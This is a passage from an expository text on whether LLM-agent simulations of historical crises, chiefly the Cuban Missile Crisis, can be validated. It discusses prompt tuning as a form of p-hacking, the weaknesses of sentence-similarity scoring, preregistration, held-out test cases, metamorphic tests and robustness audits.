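Guo and colleagues began with a one-sentence request, "I want to reproduce the Cuban Missile Crisis", and kept adjusting it in response to the results. In the final version, they ask for several experiments, the first of which should "reconstruct the historical events as accurately as possible". They print only the first and last wordings, so readers can't tell how many attempts the match took.

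They also intervened during the runs by introducing sudden events on 19, 23 and 24 October, which temporarily raised the simulated probability of war. In the revised version, a supervising agent can also insert a "correction event" when a run departs from the storyline.

A simulation can reasonably inject events that the governments did not control, such as the loss of a reconnaissance plane over Cuba on 27 October, to which the real Kennedy had to respond. Correction events, however, respond to the agents' own choices. If the American agent preferred an air strike and the program pushed the story back towards a blockade, the log would show a blockade that the agent hadn't chosen. A run corrected in this way could end as history did even if the agents were poor models of both governments.

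The storyline would show how much of the real course of events the agents had to follow, but Guo and colleagues don't print it. Their appendix gives the script's goal, its 29 factors and the 12 values of each factor. The storyline probably contained much of the history, because GPT-4o must have been trained on many accounts of the crisis, it was asked to reconstruct the events, and the script's first scenario is labelled "historical calibration". Whether the storyline also stated the ending is unknown.

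The match is unlikely to come from the printed numbers. In the scenario meant to represent 1962, strategic nuclear strength is 0.90 for the United States and 0.85 for the Soviet Union, although the Americans had a large lead at the time. Six of the 12 scenarios set the deployment of missiles in Cuba to zero, which removes the cause of the crisis. The request was for an analysis that separated the effect of each factor, but 12 scenarios are too few to do that for 29 factors.

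### What the scores show

Guo and colleagues compared the agents' decisions with a list of ten dated events. They scored the similarity out of 100 in two ways, once with Sentence-BERT, a program that compares the meaning of sentences, and once by asking GPT-5-mini to judge it. They then repeated the simulation with a Kennedy who always took a hard line.

| Run | Ending | Sentence-BERT | GPT-5-mini |
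|---|---|---|---|
| Historical scenario | Peace, but tense relations | 53.50 | 72.50 |
| Kennedy always hardline | Limited conflict | 50.88 | 66.30 |

The earlier version of the paper gives 73.40 instead of 72.50, and 52.88 instead of 50.88. Guo and colleagues also reworded the list of real events between versions. For example, the entry for 27 October changed from Kennedy showing restraint to Kennedy ignoring Khrushchev's second letter and answering the first. Yet the Sentence-BERT score for the historical scenario is 53.50 in both versions. Rewording one of two texts almost always changes their similarity score, so the printed list may not be the text they scored.

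The peaceful ending is weak evidence because 71% of the 243 combinations of settings also ended in "peace with tension". Even if the historical settings always led to peace, this result would favour them over a random combination by only about 1.4 to 1 (1/0.71).

The hardline run counts partly in the simulation's favour, because the agents reached a different ending when their instructions changed. Peace was therefore not fixed in advance for every run. The similarity scores, however, fall by only 2.6 points on one measure and 6.2 on the other when the ending changes from a negotiated withdrawal to an armed clash between the superpowers.

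### Why sentence similarity misses the ending

Sentence-BERT turns each sentence into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Training adjusts the program so that sentences with similar content get similar lists. The usual way to compare two embeddings, a and b, is cosine similarity, which measures how closely they point in the same direction:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of matching numbers, and |a| and |b| are the lengths of the two lists treated as arrows. Suppose an embedding had only three numbers, for ships, Cuba and restraint. A decision to blockade Cuba and wait might be (3, 2, 1), and a decision to blockade it and open fire (3, 2, −1). Their similarity is (9 + 4 − 1) / 14, or 0.86, although they differ on the most important point, whether to open fire. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers with less clear meanings, but a shared topic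 can outweigh an opposite meaning in the same way.

Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, tested newer embedding models for this fault. In one example, eight of nine models scored the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" as closer to its negation than to a paraphrase, and the ninth scored the two equally. Across pairs of sentences that people had rated nearly identical in meaning, the negation was scored as closer than the paraphrase about 23% of the time. In *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), two almost identical sentences about grant funding had a similarity score of 0.96, and negating one of them raised it to 0.98.

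Cao also found that most models gave scores between 0.2 and 0.8 to pairs that people considered dissimilar. A score of 53.50 therefore doesn't mean that the agents made 53.5% of the real decisions. A log of some other Cold War crisis might score nearly as high against the same list, but Guo and colleagues don't report that comparison.

GPT-5-mini can understand a negation, so the hardline run's drop of only 6.2 points needs another explanation, and part of it may be averaging. If the score is an average over the ten events, getting one completely wrong can lower it by at most 10 points, even if that one was the decision that determined how the crisis ended.

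The appendix suggests that the judge also gives higher scores to more detailed simulations. In sets of 30 runs, agents without domain knowledge or simulated emotions scored 63.2, and agents with only a name and role scored 42.1. Runs from scripts written without the directors' oversight scored 51.40, and runs without feedback to the Screenwriter scored 59.60. All four scores are below the hardline run's, which had the wrong ending. The judge may also share the directors' preferences, since GPT-5-mini served as both, and its training data covers the real crisis.

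The researchers could easily test whether either measure is fit for this purpose by writing a false list of events, in which Kennedy bombs the missile sites and the two countries go to war, and scoring the historical run against it. If the false list scored nearly as well as the true one, the measure would be detecting little more than a shared subject.

### The same crisis with a fixed prompt

*Increasing AI Explainability by LLM Driven Standard Processes* (2025) includes another simulation of the crisis, run 60 times with the same prompt. In each run, agents playing the two sides proposed moves, and an evaluator scored the outcome of each sequence of up to four moves. The program then worked backwards from the end, assuming each side would pick its best option at every turn. GPT-5 labelled every move in the chosen sequence as escalation, signalling, de-escalation or waiting.

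The researchers summarised the real crisis as one escalation (the blockade), one signal and two de-escalations. Of the 60 runs, 56 (93%) ended in de-escalation, but only 32 began with an escalation. Across all runs, 125 of 223 moves (56%) had the same label as the real move in that position. Labelling every move "de-escalation" would have matched 103 (46%). The simulation therefore reproduced the course of the crisis somewhat better than this rule, and its 93% success on the ending greatly overstates its accuracy.

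The labels are coarse, but unlike a single similarity score, they show the disagreement. Fixing the prompt also prevents adjustments between runs, but not before the first run, and GPT models' training data includes the outcome in any case.

### What the script system can claim

The main aim of *From Script to Stage* was to design simulations, and the evidence for that part is better. With the directors' oversight, 29 of 30 scripts were complete and in the correct format, compared with 13 of 30 without it. The oversight raised the average writing time from about 5 minutes to 102. Guo and colleagues also asked 25 sociologists and 25 computer scientists to choose the best of ten scripts in each of 50 sets, and had five LLMs make the same choices. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement among the scientists was 0.77 and did not change when the models were added, so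 the models chose scripts much as the experts did.

This supports the claim that people without programming skills could use the system to draft an experiment. But "high quality" in the first test means only that a script has every required part in the right format, and experts can agree on a script without showing that its results will be true. The evidence doesn't justify Guo and colleagues' further conclusion that the system reproduces historical outcomes, because they adjusted the request until the output improved and then used the same crisis to judge the system.

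### Adjust, rerun, stop at a match

Rewording a prompt after seeing its result is a form of calibration, and the usual one in the studies that Larooij and Törnberg reviewed. It becomes misleading when researchers stop at the first good match and present that run as a test. *Prompt-Hacking* (2025) compares the practice to p-hacking, in which a researcher tries one statistical analysis after another until a result looks significant. Researchers may reword prompts this way without intending to deceive anyone, since each revision can seem like an improvement.

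Suppose a simulation knows nothing about 1962 and picks one of four endings at random: peace, limited conflict, conventional war or nuclear war. It has a 25% chance of producing peace. If the researcher rewords the prompt and tries again, the chance of at least one match in n independent attempts is

1 − (1 − 0.25)ⁿ

A stricter researcher might also require the simulation to match three decisions along the way. If each is a random choice from three options, the chance per attempt is 1/4 × (1/3)³, or 1 in 108.

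| Attempts | Chance of matching the ending | Chance of matching the ending and three decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 0.9% |
| 5 | 76% | 5% |
| 10 | 94% | 9% |
| 20 | 99.7% | 17% |
| 100 | Nearly 100% | 61% |

The extra attempts also remove nearly all of the match's value as evidence. Suppose a sound simulation gets the ending right in 90% of runs and a random choice gets it right in 25%. A match on the only attempt then favours soundness over random choice by 3.6 to 1. With ten attempts, a sound simulation would almost certainly match at least once, but a random one would do so 94% of the time, so the odds shrink to 1.06 to 1. Real adjustment produces a match in fewer attempts, because a researcher who sees a run end in war will reword the prompt to make the leaders more cautious.

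Similarity scores rise in the same way. If rewording the prompt typically moves a score up or down by about four points (one standard deviation), the best of ten attempts will score about six points above the average, which is as large as the gap between the peaceful and hardline runs on GPT-5-mini's measure.

Small changes to a simulation can give researchers very different results to choose from. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had LLM agents play ten rounds of a game in which each player chooses to cooperate or betray the other. They described the same character in prose, as a list or as a table. Changing the format alone shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation rate by up to 76 percentage points, but another model's by only one. A crisis simulation could be just as sensitive to the format of a government's profile,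 and researchers would have to try several formats to find out.

Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, measured how far such choices can change a published finding. An earlier study had used GPT-3 to imitate American survey respondents, and its pattern of answers correlated at 0.72 with the real one. Cummins repeated the procedure with 66 defensible combinations of model, prompt style and settings. Of these, 53 gave usable results, with correlations ranging from 0.23 to 0.84 and a median of 0.58. A researcher who tried them all could report the best result accurately and still mislead readers. The settings that did best here had been among the weaker ones in Cummins's other test, so a combination that works for one task can't be assumed to work for another. Cummins cautions that both tests concern surveys and that the findings may not apply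 in the same way to simulations with interacting agents.

### Freezing the prompt and keeping a log

The first safeguard is to fix everything before the runs that will be compared with the historical record. For the missile crisis, this means fixing the prompts, the agents' profiles, the model, the number of runs, the dates of injected events, the list of real decisions and the score needed for a match. Any correction event would have to be switched off, or at least counted and reported.

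*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes a stricter version. Researchers publish their full procedure, with rules for which future models are eligible, and then run it on the first eligible model to appear. Because that model doesn't exist when they publish, they can't have adjusted the prompt to it. Thomas and colleagues tested this on tasks with known answers. In one, an LLM had to find AI-written texts among peer reviews from 2020, before public chatbots existed. When a prompt or setting produced a false finding on one model, 73.9% of the time it did not do so on the next model released. In a second task, on diets, the figure was 72.7%. They then registered their own plan in March 2026. Of the seven configurations that had given false findings on the previous model, six did not on the next.

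For simulations of history, this solves only part of the problem. A prompt tuned to a quirk of GPT-4o may well stop working on a newer model, but a prompt that instructs the simulated Kennedy to distrust the generals and look for a private bargain will work on almost any model, because it describes what happened. Freezing the prompt doesn't solve this either, because its author already knows the outcome.

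The second safeguard is a record of every attempt, including the failures. *Keeping modelling notebooks with TRACE* (2021) recommends that modellers record each revision in a notebook, as laboratory scientists do. A reader of *From Script to Stage* could then see the score of the one-sentence request and how much each rewording added. Researchers can also report the results of all reasonable settings together. Cummins recommends plotting each result, and in the stadium study Zhao and colleagues likewise judge a simulation by everything its permitted settings can produce. If 47 of 50 sensible prompts gave a peaceful ending, the result would depend little on the researcher's choice of prompt.

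### A second crisis

The strongest safeguard is to test the finished simulation on another event that wasn't used to adjust it. A prompt adjusted to match one crisis can overfit it, much as the equations for Kursk overfitted a single battle. *General Social Agents* (Manning and Horton, 2025) gives an example from a game in which one player decides how much of $20 to share. The instruction "you randomly offer between $6 and $9" may reproduce people's offers perfectly, but it makes no sense when the sum is $5. "You are self-interested but fair" can work for both sums. Testing the first instruction on held-out offers from the same $20 game would not expose the problem, because those offers follow the same pattern.

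An instruction to blockade the island and trade away some missiles has the same weakness of fitting only the 1962 crisis. An instruction to avoid steps that leave the other side no way to retreat could apply to any crisis, and simulating a second one would show whether it helps.

Manning and Horton tried this approach on a large scale. They wrote instructions based on a theory of how far ahead people reason, tuned them on a few games, and had 4,500 people play 1,500 games drawn at random from 883,320 new ones. On average, agents with the instructions gave 1.54 times as much probability to the choices people made as agents without them did. In an earlier round of tests, they also tried instructions with no basis in theory, such as imitating historical figures. With some of these, the agents matched people in one game but not in others.

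The Berlin crisis of 1961 would be a weak second test. It involved the same two leaders, but it also ended without a war, so a prompt that always produces peace would pass. The Kargil conflict of 1999 is a harder test, because India and Pakistan fought a limited war even though both had nuclear weapons. In the example above, a prompt that matched 1962 only by luck after ten attempts would have a 25% chance of getting Kargil right, so a match on the first attempt again counts 3.6 to 1 in the prompt's favour. Kargil will also be in the model's training data, so the researchers would still need to check for recall. If the prompt failed and they reworded it, Kargil would become part of the calibration and they would need a third crisis.

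## From reproducing a record to answering what-if questions

A prompt that correctly reproduces both the Cuban Missile Crisis and Kargil has been tested only on events that happened. Researchers often build simulations of history to ask about events that didn't happen, such as an American air strike on Cuba. They check the simulation against the record, then rely on it where there is no record. Nobody can check the what-if answers for a war, but *Reproducing History Is Not Enough* (Abdul-Muumin, Amiri Golilarz and colleagues, 2026) tests this approach on business processes, where the rules are fully known and every what-if question therefore has a correct answer.

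### A program that matched the past and got the change wrong

The study concerns programs that LLMs write from a document setting out a process, such as the handling of loan applications, and records of past periods. In the loan example, the program calculates when each application will be finished. People can use it to work out what would have happened if, say, one employee had been away for a morning. Before accepting such a program, developers usually run a history check, in which they feed it the recorded inputs and compare its output with the recorded outcomes.

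In one loan process, every applicant on record had taken exactly one day to complete a form. One program read each applicant's time from the records but used the one day stated in the rules instead. It reproduced every recorded outcome in all four runs, which gave it a perfect score on the history check. But when the what-if question was what would have happened if one applicant had finished the form in a second, the program still allowed a day, so its answer was a day late. It also gave wrong times for other applicants waiting for the same staff.

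No comparison with those records could have exposed the fault, because a program that uses the recorded time and one that ignores it give identical output as long as every form takes a day. This is another example of equifinality, like the equations for Kursk.

### How the study measured wrong answers

Five LLMs wrote the programs on three platforms, which accepted 86 of them. Abdul-Muumin and colleagues then asked 547 questions about loans, a pharmacy, a manufacturer and a computer cluster. Each question changes one thing in a recorded period and asks for one outcome. Some of the changes don't affect that outcome, so a check can't do well by rejecting every answer that matches the recorded outcome.

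To get exact answers, the researchers had to keep chance the same across runs. If a simulator takes random numbers from a single list in order, removing one applicant gives every later applicant a different number, so the runs with and without that applicant differ for reasons unrelated to the removal. Abdul-Muumin and colleagues assigned each random number to a particular applicant and step, so that the runs differed only in the change and its consequences. They calculated the correct answers with separate programs, which they checked against independently written ones.

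Their own method, a software library called Vouch, starts with a strict history check and adds small tests of the change the question asks about. For the loan question, it adds an hour to another applicant's form. That applicant's results must change, but everything before the form must stay the same. The faulty program fails because its output doesn't change. Vouch releases an answer only if at least one relevant test passed and none failed. It never uses the correct answer.

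The table covers the 62 programs by Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, which faced 7,056 combinations of program and question.

| Check | Share of questions with a released answer | Wrong answers released | Wrong share of released answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The platform's own acceptance test | 90.0% | 277 | 4.4% |
| History check | 85.1% | 207 | 3.4% |
| History check and tests of randomly chosen kinds of change | 84.9% | 205 | 3.4% |
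| History check and tests aimed at the requested change (Vouch) | 80.1% | 5 | 0.1% |

Three-quarters of the wrong answers came from programs that had reproduced the period in question exactly. The tests aimed at the change removed 202 of these 207 answers but also held back another 153 correct ones. Tests of other kinds of change removed almost none of the wrong answers.

Of the 277 errors, 195 followed a change in the probability that an application takes one route through the process instead of another. These probabilities had been constant throughout the records. For one such question, six programs that had passed the history check all gave the recorded finishing time of about 13 hours, when the correct answer was 57.5 hours. The programs gave a wrong answer in 31% of the cases with a changed route probability and in 1.3% of other cases.

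A history check therefore tests a simulation's response only to conditions that varied in the record. The record of a single war has no such variation. July 1914 had one assassination, one German army and one British cabinet, so matching that record gives no direct evidence of how the simulation would respond to a different army or cabinet.

### Limits of the study

Nearly all of the gain came from one platform, which produced 202 of the 207 wrong answers left after the history check. On another platform, the history check and Vouch each left five wrong answers. The third platform's programs made no errors. Abdul-Muumin and colleagues wrote the tests by hand, one for each kind of change, so a fault that no test targets could still go undetected. Claude models also helped write the reference programs. If they misread a rule in the same way as the Claude models that wrote the simulators, the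 scoring would miss the error.

The method also did not help when the rules changed. When the process had one more employee than the programs were built for, 47.1% of the programs' answers were wrong. The history check detected the problem because the researchers had records from the new conditions, but Vouch then released no answers. A cruder check, which accepted an answer only if an LLM reached the same one by reading the document, released answers to 47.4% of the questions, all of them correct.

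The low overall error rate is no reason for confidence in historical simulations. The programs only had to follow documents that stated every rule and even printed the random numbers, whereas no document states the rules by which the governments of 1914 acted.

### Tests of direction

Software testers call this approach metamorphic testing. According to *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), it checks the relations between several related runs instead of comparing each output with a known correct one. *AI-Driven Tools in Modern Software Quality Assurance* (2025) describes the most common relations, in which a change to the input should leave the output unchanged, raise it or lower it. Its example is a European job-search website where adding a restrictive keyword increased the number of results instead of reducing it. That is clearly a fault,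 even though nobody knows the right number of jobs.

LLMs don't reliably pass such tests. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) describes mixed results from about 560,000 of them on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2. It also points out that a failed test in ordinary software can be traced to a particular place in the code, whereas an LLM's failure may come from somewhere in billions of parameters.

In the invented quarrel between Brack and Holm, doubling the granary should never make Holm pay sooner. A researcher can test this without knowing when a real Holm would have paid. The test can reveal a flaw in a simulation but can't show that the simulation is accurate, because a simulation passes whether Holm holds out a day longer or a year longer.

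### What can stand in for the correct answer in a war

Some rules hold in any possible history. If a researcher changes an event on 27 October 1962, nothing that happened on 22 October may change. A government that has fallen can't sign a treaty, and an army without shells can't bombard anyone. A simulation that breaks these rules is wrong, however historians interpret the period. The rules are weak tests, though, because a simulation can obey all of them and still have its ministers behave absurdly.

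Historical explanations provide stronger tests. If, as Mombauer argues, Germany's leaders feared that Russia would soon be too strong, a simulated Germany facing a Russia that is not rearming should be less eager for war. WarAgent's changed triggers are a test of this kind, as is the simulation with a hardline Kennedy, which ended in limited conflict. However, historians may disagree about the direction of an effect. An early British promise to fight for France might have made Germany more cautious, or France and Russia bolder. If a simulation fails such a test, either the simulation or the explanation may be wrong.

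Theories of international relations have the same limitation. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) changes the number of powers in a conflict game, whether the game has a fixed end, and whether the players can communicate, and compares the results with these theories. It doesn't claim that LLMs behave like real states. LLMs also learn these theories in training, so an agent that behaves as a theory predicts may be reproducing the theory.

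Other events in the record are the best substitute, because they involve real changes in conditions. A researcher could use the same prompts to simulate one of the earlier crises that ended in a conference, and check that war breaks out less often than in simulations of the July Crisis. The model could still get the right answer by recalling what happened, so the researcher would need the same safeguards as in a retrodiction.

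Because LLM output is partly random, direction tests also need many runs. Suppose a simulated crisis ends in war half the time whatever the researcher changes. With three runs of each version, as in WarAgent's experiments, the version expected to have more wars will do so 34% of the time by chance. If a change cuts the risk of war from 60% to 40%, the higher-risk version will produce more wars only 54% of the time with three runs of each version, but more than 99% of the time with 100 runs of each. Several tests are better than one, since a simulation that moves in a random direction passes a single test half the time but five independent tests only once in 32.

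Researchers can also judge the reasoning behind a counterfactual. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of What If*, asked six LLMs 220 open questions, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never been widely adopted. They scored each answer on whether it kept to the premise, covered the main causal steps, expressed suitable uncertainty and supported each causal link in its text. The best model, GPT-5.5, scored 64.62 out of 100. All six models scored 8 to 16 points lower on causal links for historical and social questions than for scientific and technical ones.

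The models often drifted back to real history. In a simulation of 1914 without an assassination, for example, ministers might behave as if the archduke had been shot. The scores also have weaknesses. GPT-5.4, which is closely related to the winning model, did all the scoring, and it checked whether the text supported a causal link, not whether the link was true. An invented but well-explained chain of events could therefore score highly.

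### Repeatable is not the same as accurate

Exactly repeatable runs don't solve the problem of chance. Colmenero-Fernández and Ortega Alvarado achieved them, on a fixed type of hardware, for the warrior and the blacksmith in Iron Age Iberia. They also varied whether the warrior, Artai, arrives with all the money he owes, part of it or none. But if Artai says something different because he has fewer coins, all the text after that can change too. In the loan study, every applicant kept the same random numbers after a change, but an LLM's output has no such numbered events to hold fixed. One repeatable run of each version therefore doesn't separate the effect of the coins from chance differences in wording, so the researcher still has to vary the wording and compare many runs.

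The study also shows that a repeatable run can be wrong. To explain his missing coins, Artai claims he drove off four Atuatuci outlaws who were looking for the iron of the Silures. Both peoples existed, but the Atuatuci lived in what is now Belgium and the Silures in southern Wales, far from north-western Iberia. Under the same settings, the model would produce this unlikely story every time. Colmenero-Fernández and Ortega Alvarado accept it as a plausible addition without anachronisms, though they state that it isn't historical evidence.

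Their main result is about conversation rather than the Iron Age. They added a program that calculates how much pressure each character is under and puts suspicious or emotional thoughts into the prompt. The scene ended with a plan for the future, such as repairing the blacksmith's roof, in 12 of 21 sessions with this addition and in none of the 21 without it. The two researchers classified the endings themselves and did not compare any of them with archaeological finds. They call the study a proof of concept, which is fair. Its main contribution is that other people can rerun and inspect every step.

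### Robustness audits

A direction test changes something that should affect the outcome, and a robustness audit also changes things that shouldn't, such as the layout of a prompt. The 76-point shift in GPT-5.2's cooperation rate came from such an audit. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) extended that audit in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, running each version of the cooperate-or-betray game 30 times between two LLM agents. The table gives the largest difference in cooperation, in percentage points, between any two versions of the same content.

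| What changed | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format of the character description | 75.2 | 77.7 | 36.0 | 7.7 |
| Wording of the game's instructions | 19.3 | 3.3 | 9.0 (not significant) | 8.8 |
| Layout of the record of earlier rounds | 6.2 | 2.7 (not significant) | 13.8 (not significant) | 1.0 (not significant) |

GPT-5.2 cooperated 98.2% of the time when its character was described in plain prose and 23.0% when the description was a bulleted list. If the players were states, a researcher who tried only one of these formats would conclude that they keep the peace or that they don't, depending on the format.

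Interaction between agents can enlarge these effects. The same change of format shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation by 27.1 points on average against opponents that followed fixed rules, and by 75.2 when two LLM agents played each other. With DeepSeek, interaction reduced the effect slightly. Testing one simulated minister alone is therefore a poor guide to how sensitive a simulated cabinet or war will be to such changes.

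Both papers audit a simulated social network of 100 agents, but their findings differ. In the May paper, GPT-5.2's results depended on how many posts each agent saw but not on how often agents were active. In the October follow-up, the reverse was true. Differences in set-up may explain this, but a single audit still can't give a permanent list of the choices that matter.

A good simulation should respond to changes that matter in the world and ignore changes in presentation. WarAgent came close to doing the reverse when its army sizes and instructions were changed. Even a simulation that gets both right needs a separate comparison with human behaviour, as Ye and colleagues acknowledge.

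### The dispute over permissible uses

In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (May 2026), Ye and colleagues argue that claims should be no stronger than the audits behind them. An exploratory simulation needs only enough checks to show that its result doesn't come from a single prompt, random seed or model. A claim about why something happens needs more checks, and policy advice needs the most. By this standard, the claim that the First World War was bound to happen would need far more than WarAgent's few runs on one model.

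They answer the objection that every research method is sensitive to its set-up by noting that other methods have developed routines for handling that sensitivity. They also reject the view that simulations should only generate hypotheses, partly because other researchers already use them to evaluate policies. That use makes audits urgent, but it doesn't show that an audited simulation can support a causal claim. A simulation could give the same wrong answer in every format and with every model, especially if all the models were trained on the same books.

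*LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, from June 2025, sets narrower limits. It argues that simulations help social science by explaining general patterns, not by copying particular events, and that LLM agents tend to behave like an average person. When GPT-4 played a number-guessing game, it often chose the most popular human answers, 33, 50 and 66, but much less often chose the many other numbers that people pick. Fewer than half of the 21 studies reviewed checked how varied the agents' behaviour was, and most of those that did found less variety than among people. Where variety is too low, the paper recommends limiting claims to broad patterns in groups.

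This limit would exclude most counterfactuals about a particular war. A simulation might support the claim that crises with more rival powers are harder to settle, but not the claim that peace would have lasted if Franz Ferdinand had survived. The objection to average agents is also more serious for a war than for a crowd, since one unusual leader can decide the outcome.

Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, are more hopeful. Their best evidence comes from a study by Hewitt and colleagues, in which GPT-4 predicted the effects of treatments in 70 preregistered experiments on Americans. The correlation between predicted and measured effects, adjusted for measurement error, was 91% for GPT-4 and 84% for members of the public. These are real what-if questions, because an experiment shows what happens when a condition changes. But the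 experiments mostly measured how individuals respond to a message or a question, which is very different from how governments respond to one another over weeks. Hewitt and colleagues also did not report how well the model predicted the effects that people found hard to predict.

Anthis and colleagues mention historical counterfactuals among the possible benefits of simulation, but don't say researchers can rely on simulated ones yet. For now they recommend using simulation for pilot studies and exploration, where a wrong idea does little harm. They treat experiments that nobody could run on people, such as a nationwide change of policy, as the hardest use. They also list unsolved problems, including agents that are too agreeable and agents that match human behaviour for non-human reasons.

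Later work has mostly kept the same caution. *SocioVerse2* (2026), a simulation with 19,235 agents, states that claims about real-world causes need outside validation. *Recalibrating the Compass* (2025) separates studies that try to reproduce known effects from those that simulate new phenomena, often with no human data for comparison. *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* warns that readers may treat a simulator as a guide to causes or policy when researchers have tested only whether its text sounds plausible.

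All sides therefore accept exploration, but they disagree about what would justify anything more. Exploration can be useful to historians if it sends them back to the sources. If war in a simulated July Crisis depended on what Berlin believed about Britain, a historian could look for evidence of that belief in letters and minutes. Anthis and colleagues would like researchers to publish a simulation's predictions before anyone collects the data. Historians can't do this for the outcome of a past war, but they could record what a simulation implies about the contents of a closed archive before it opens.
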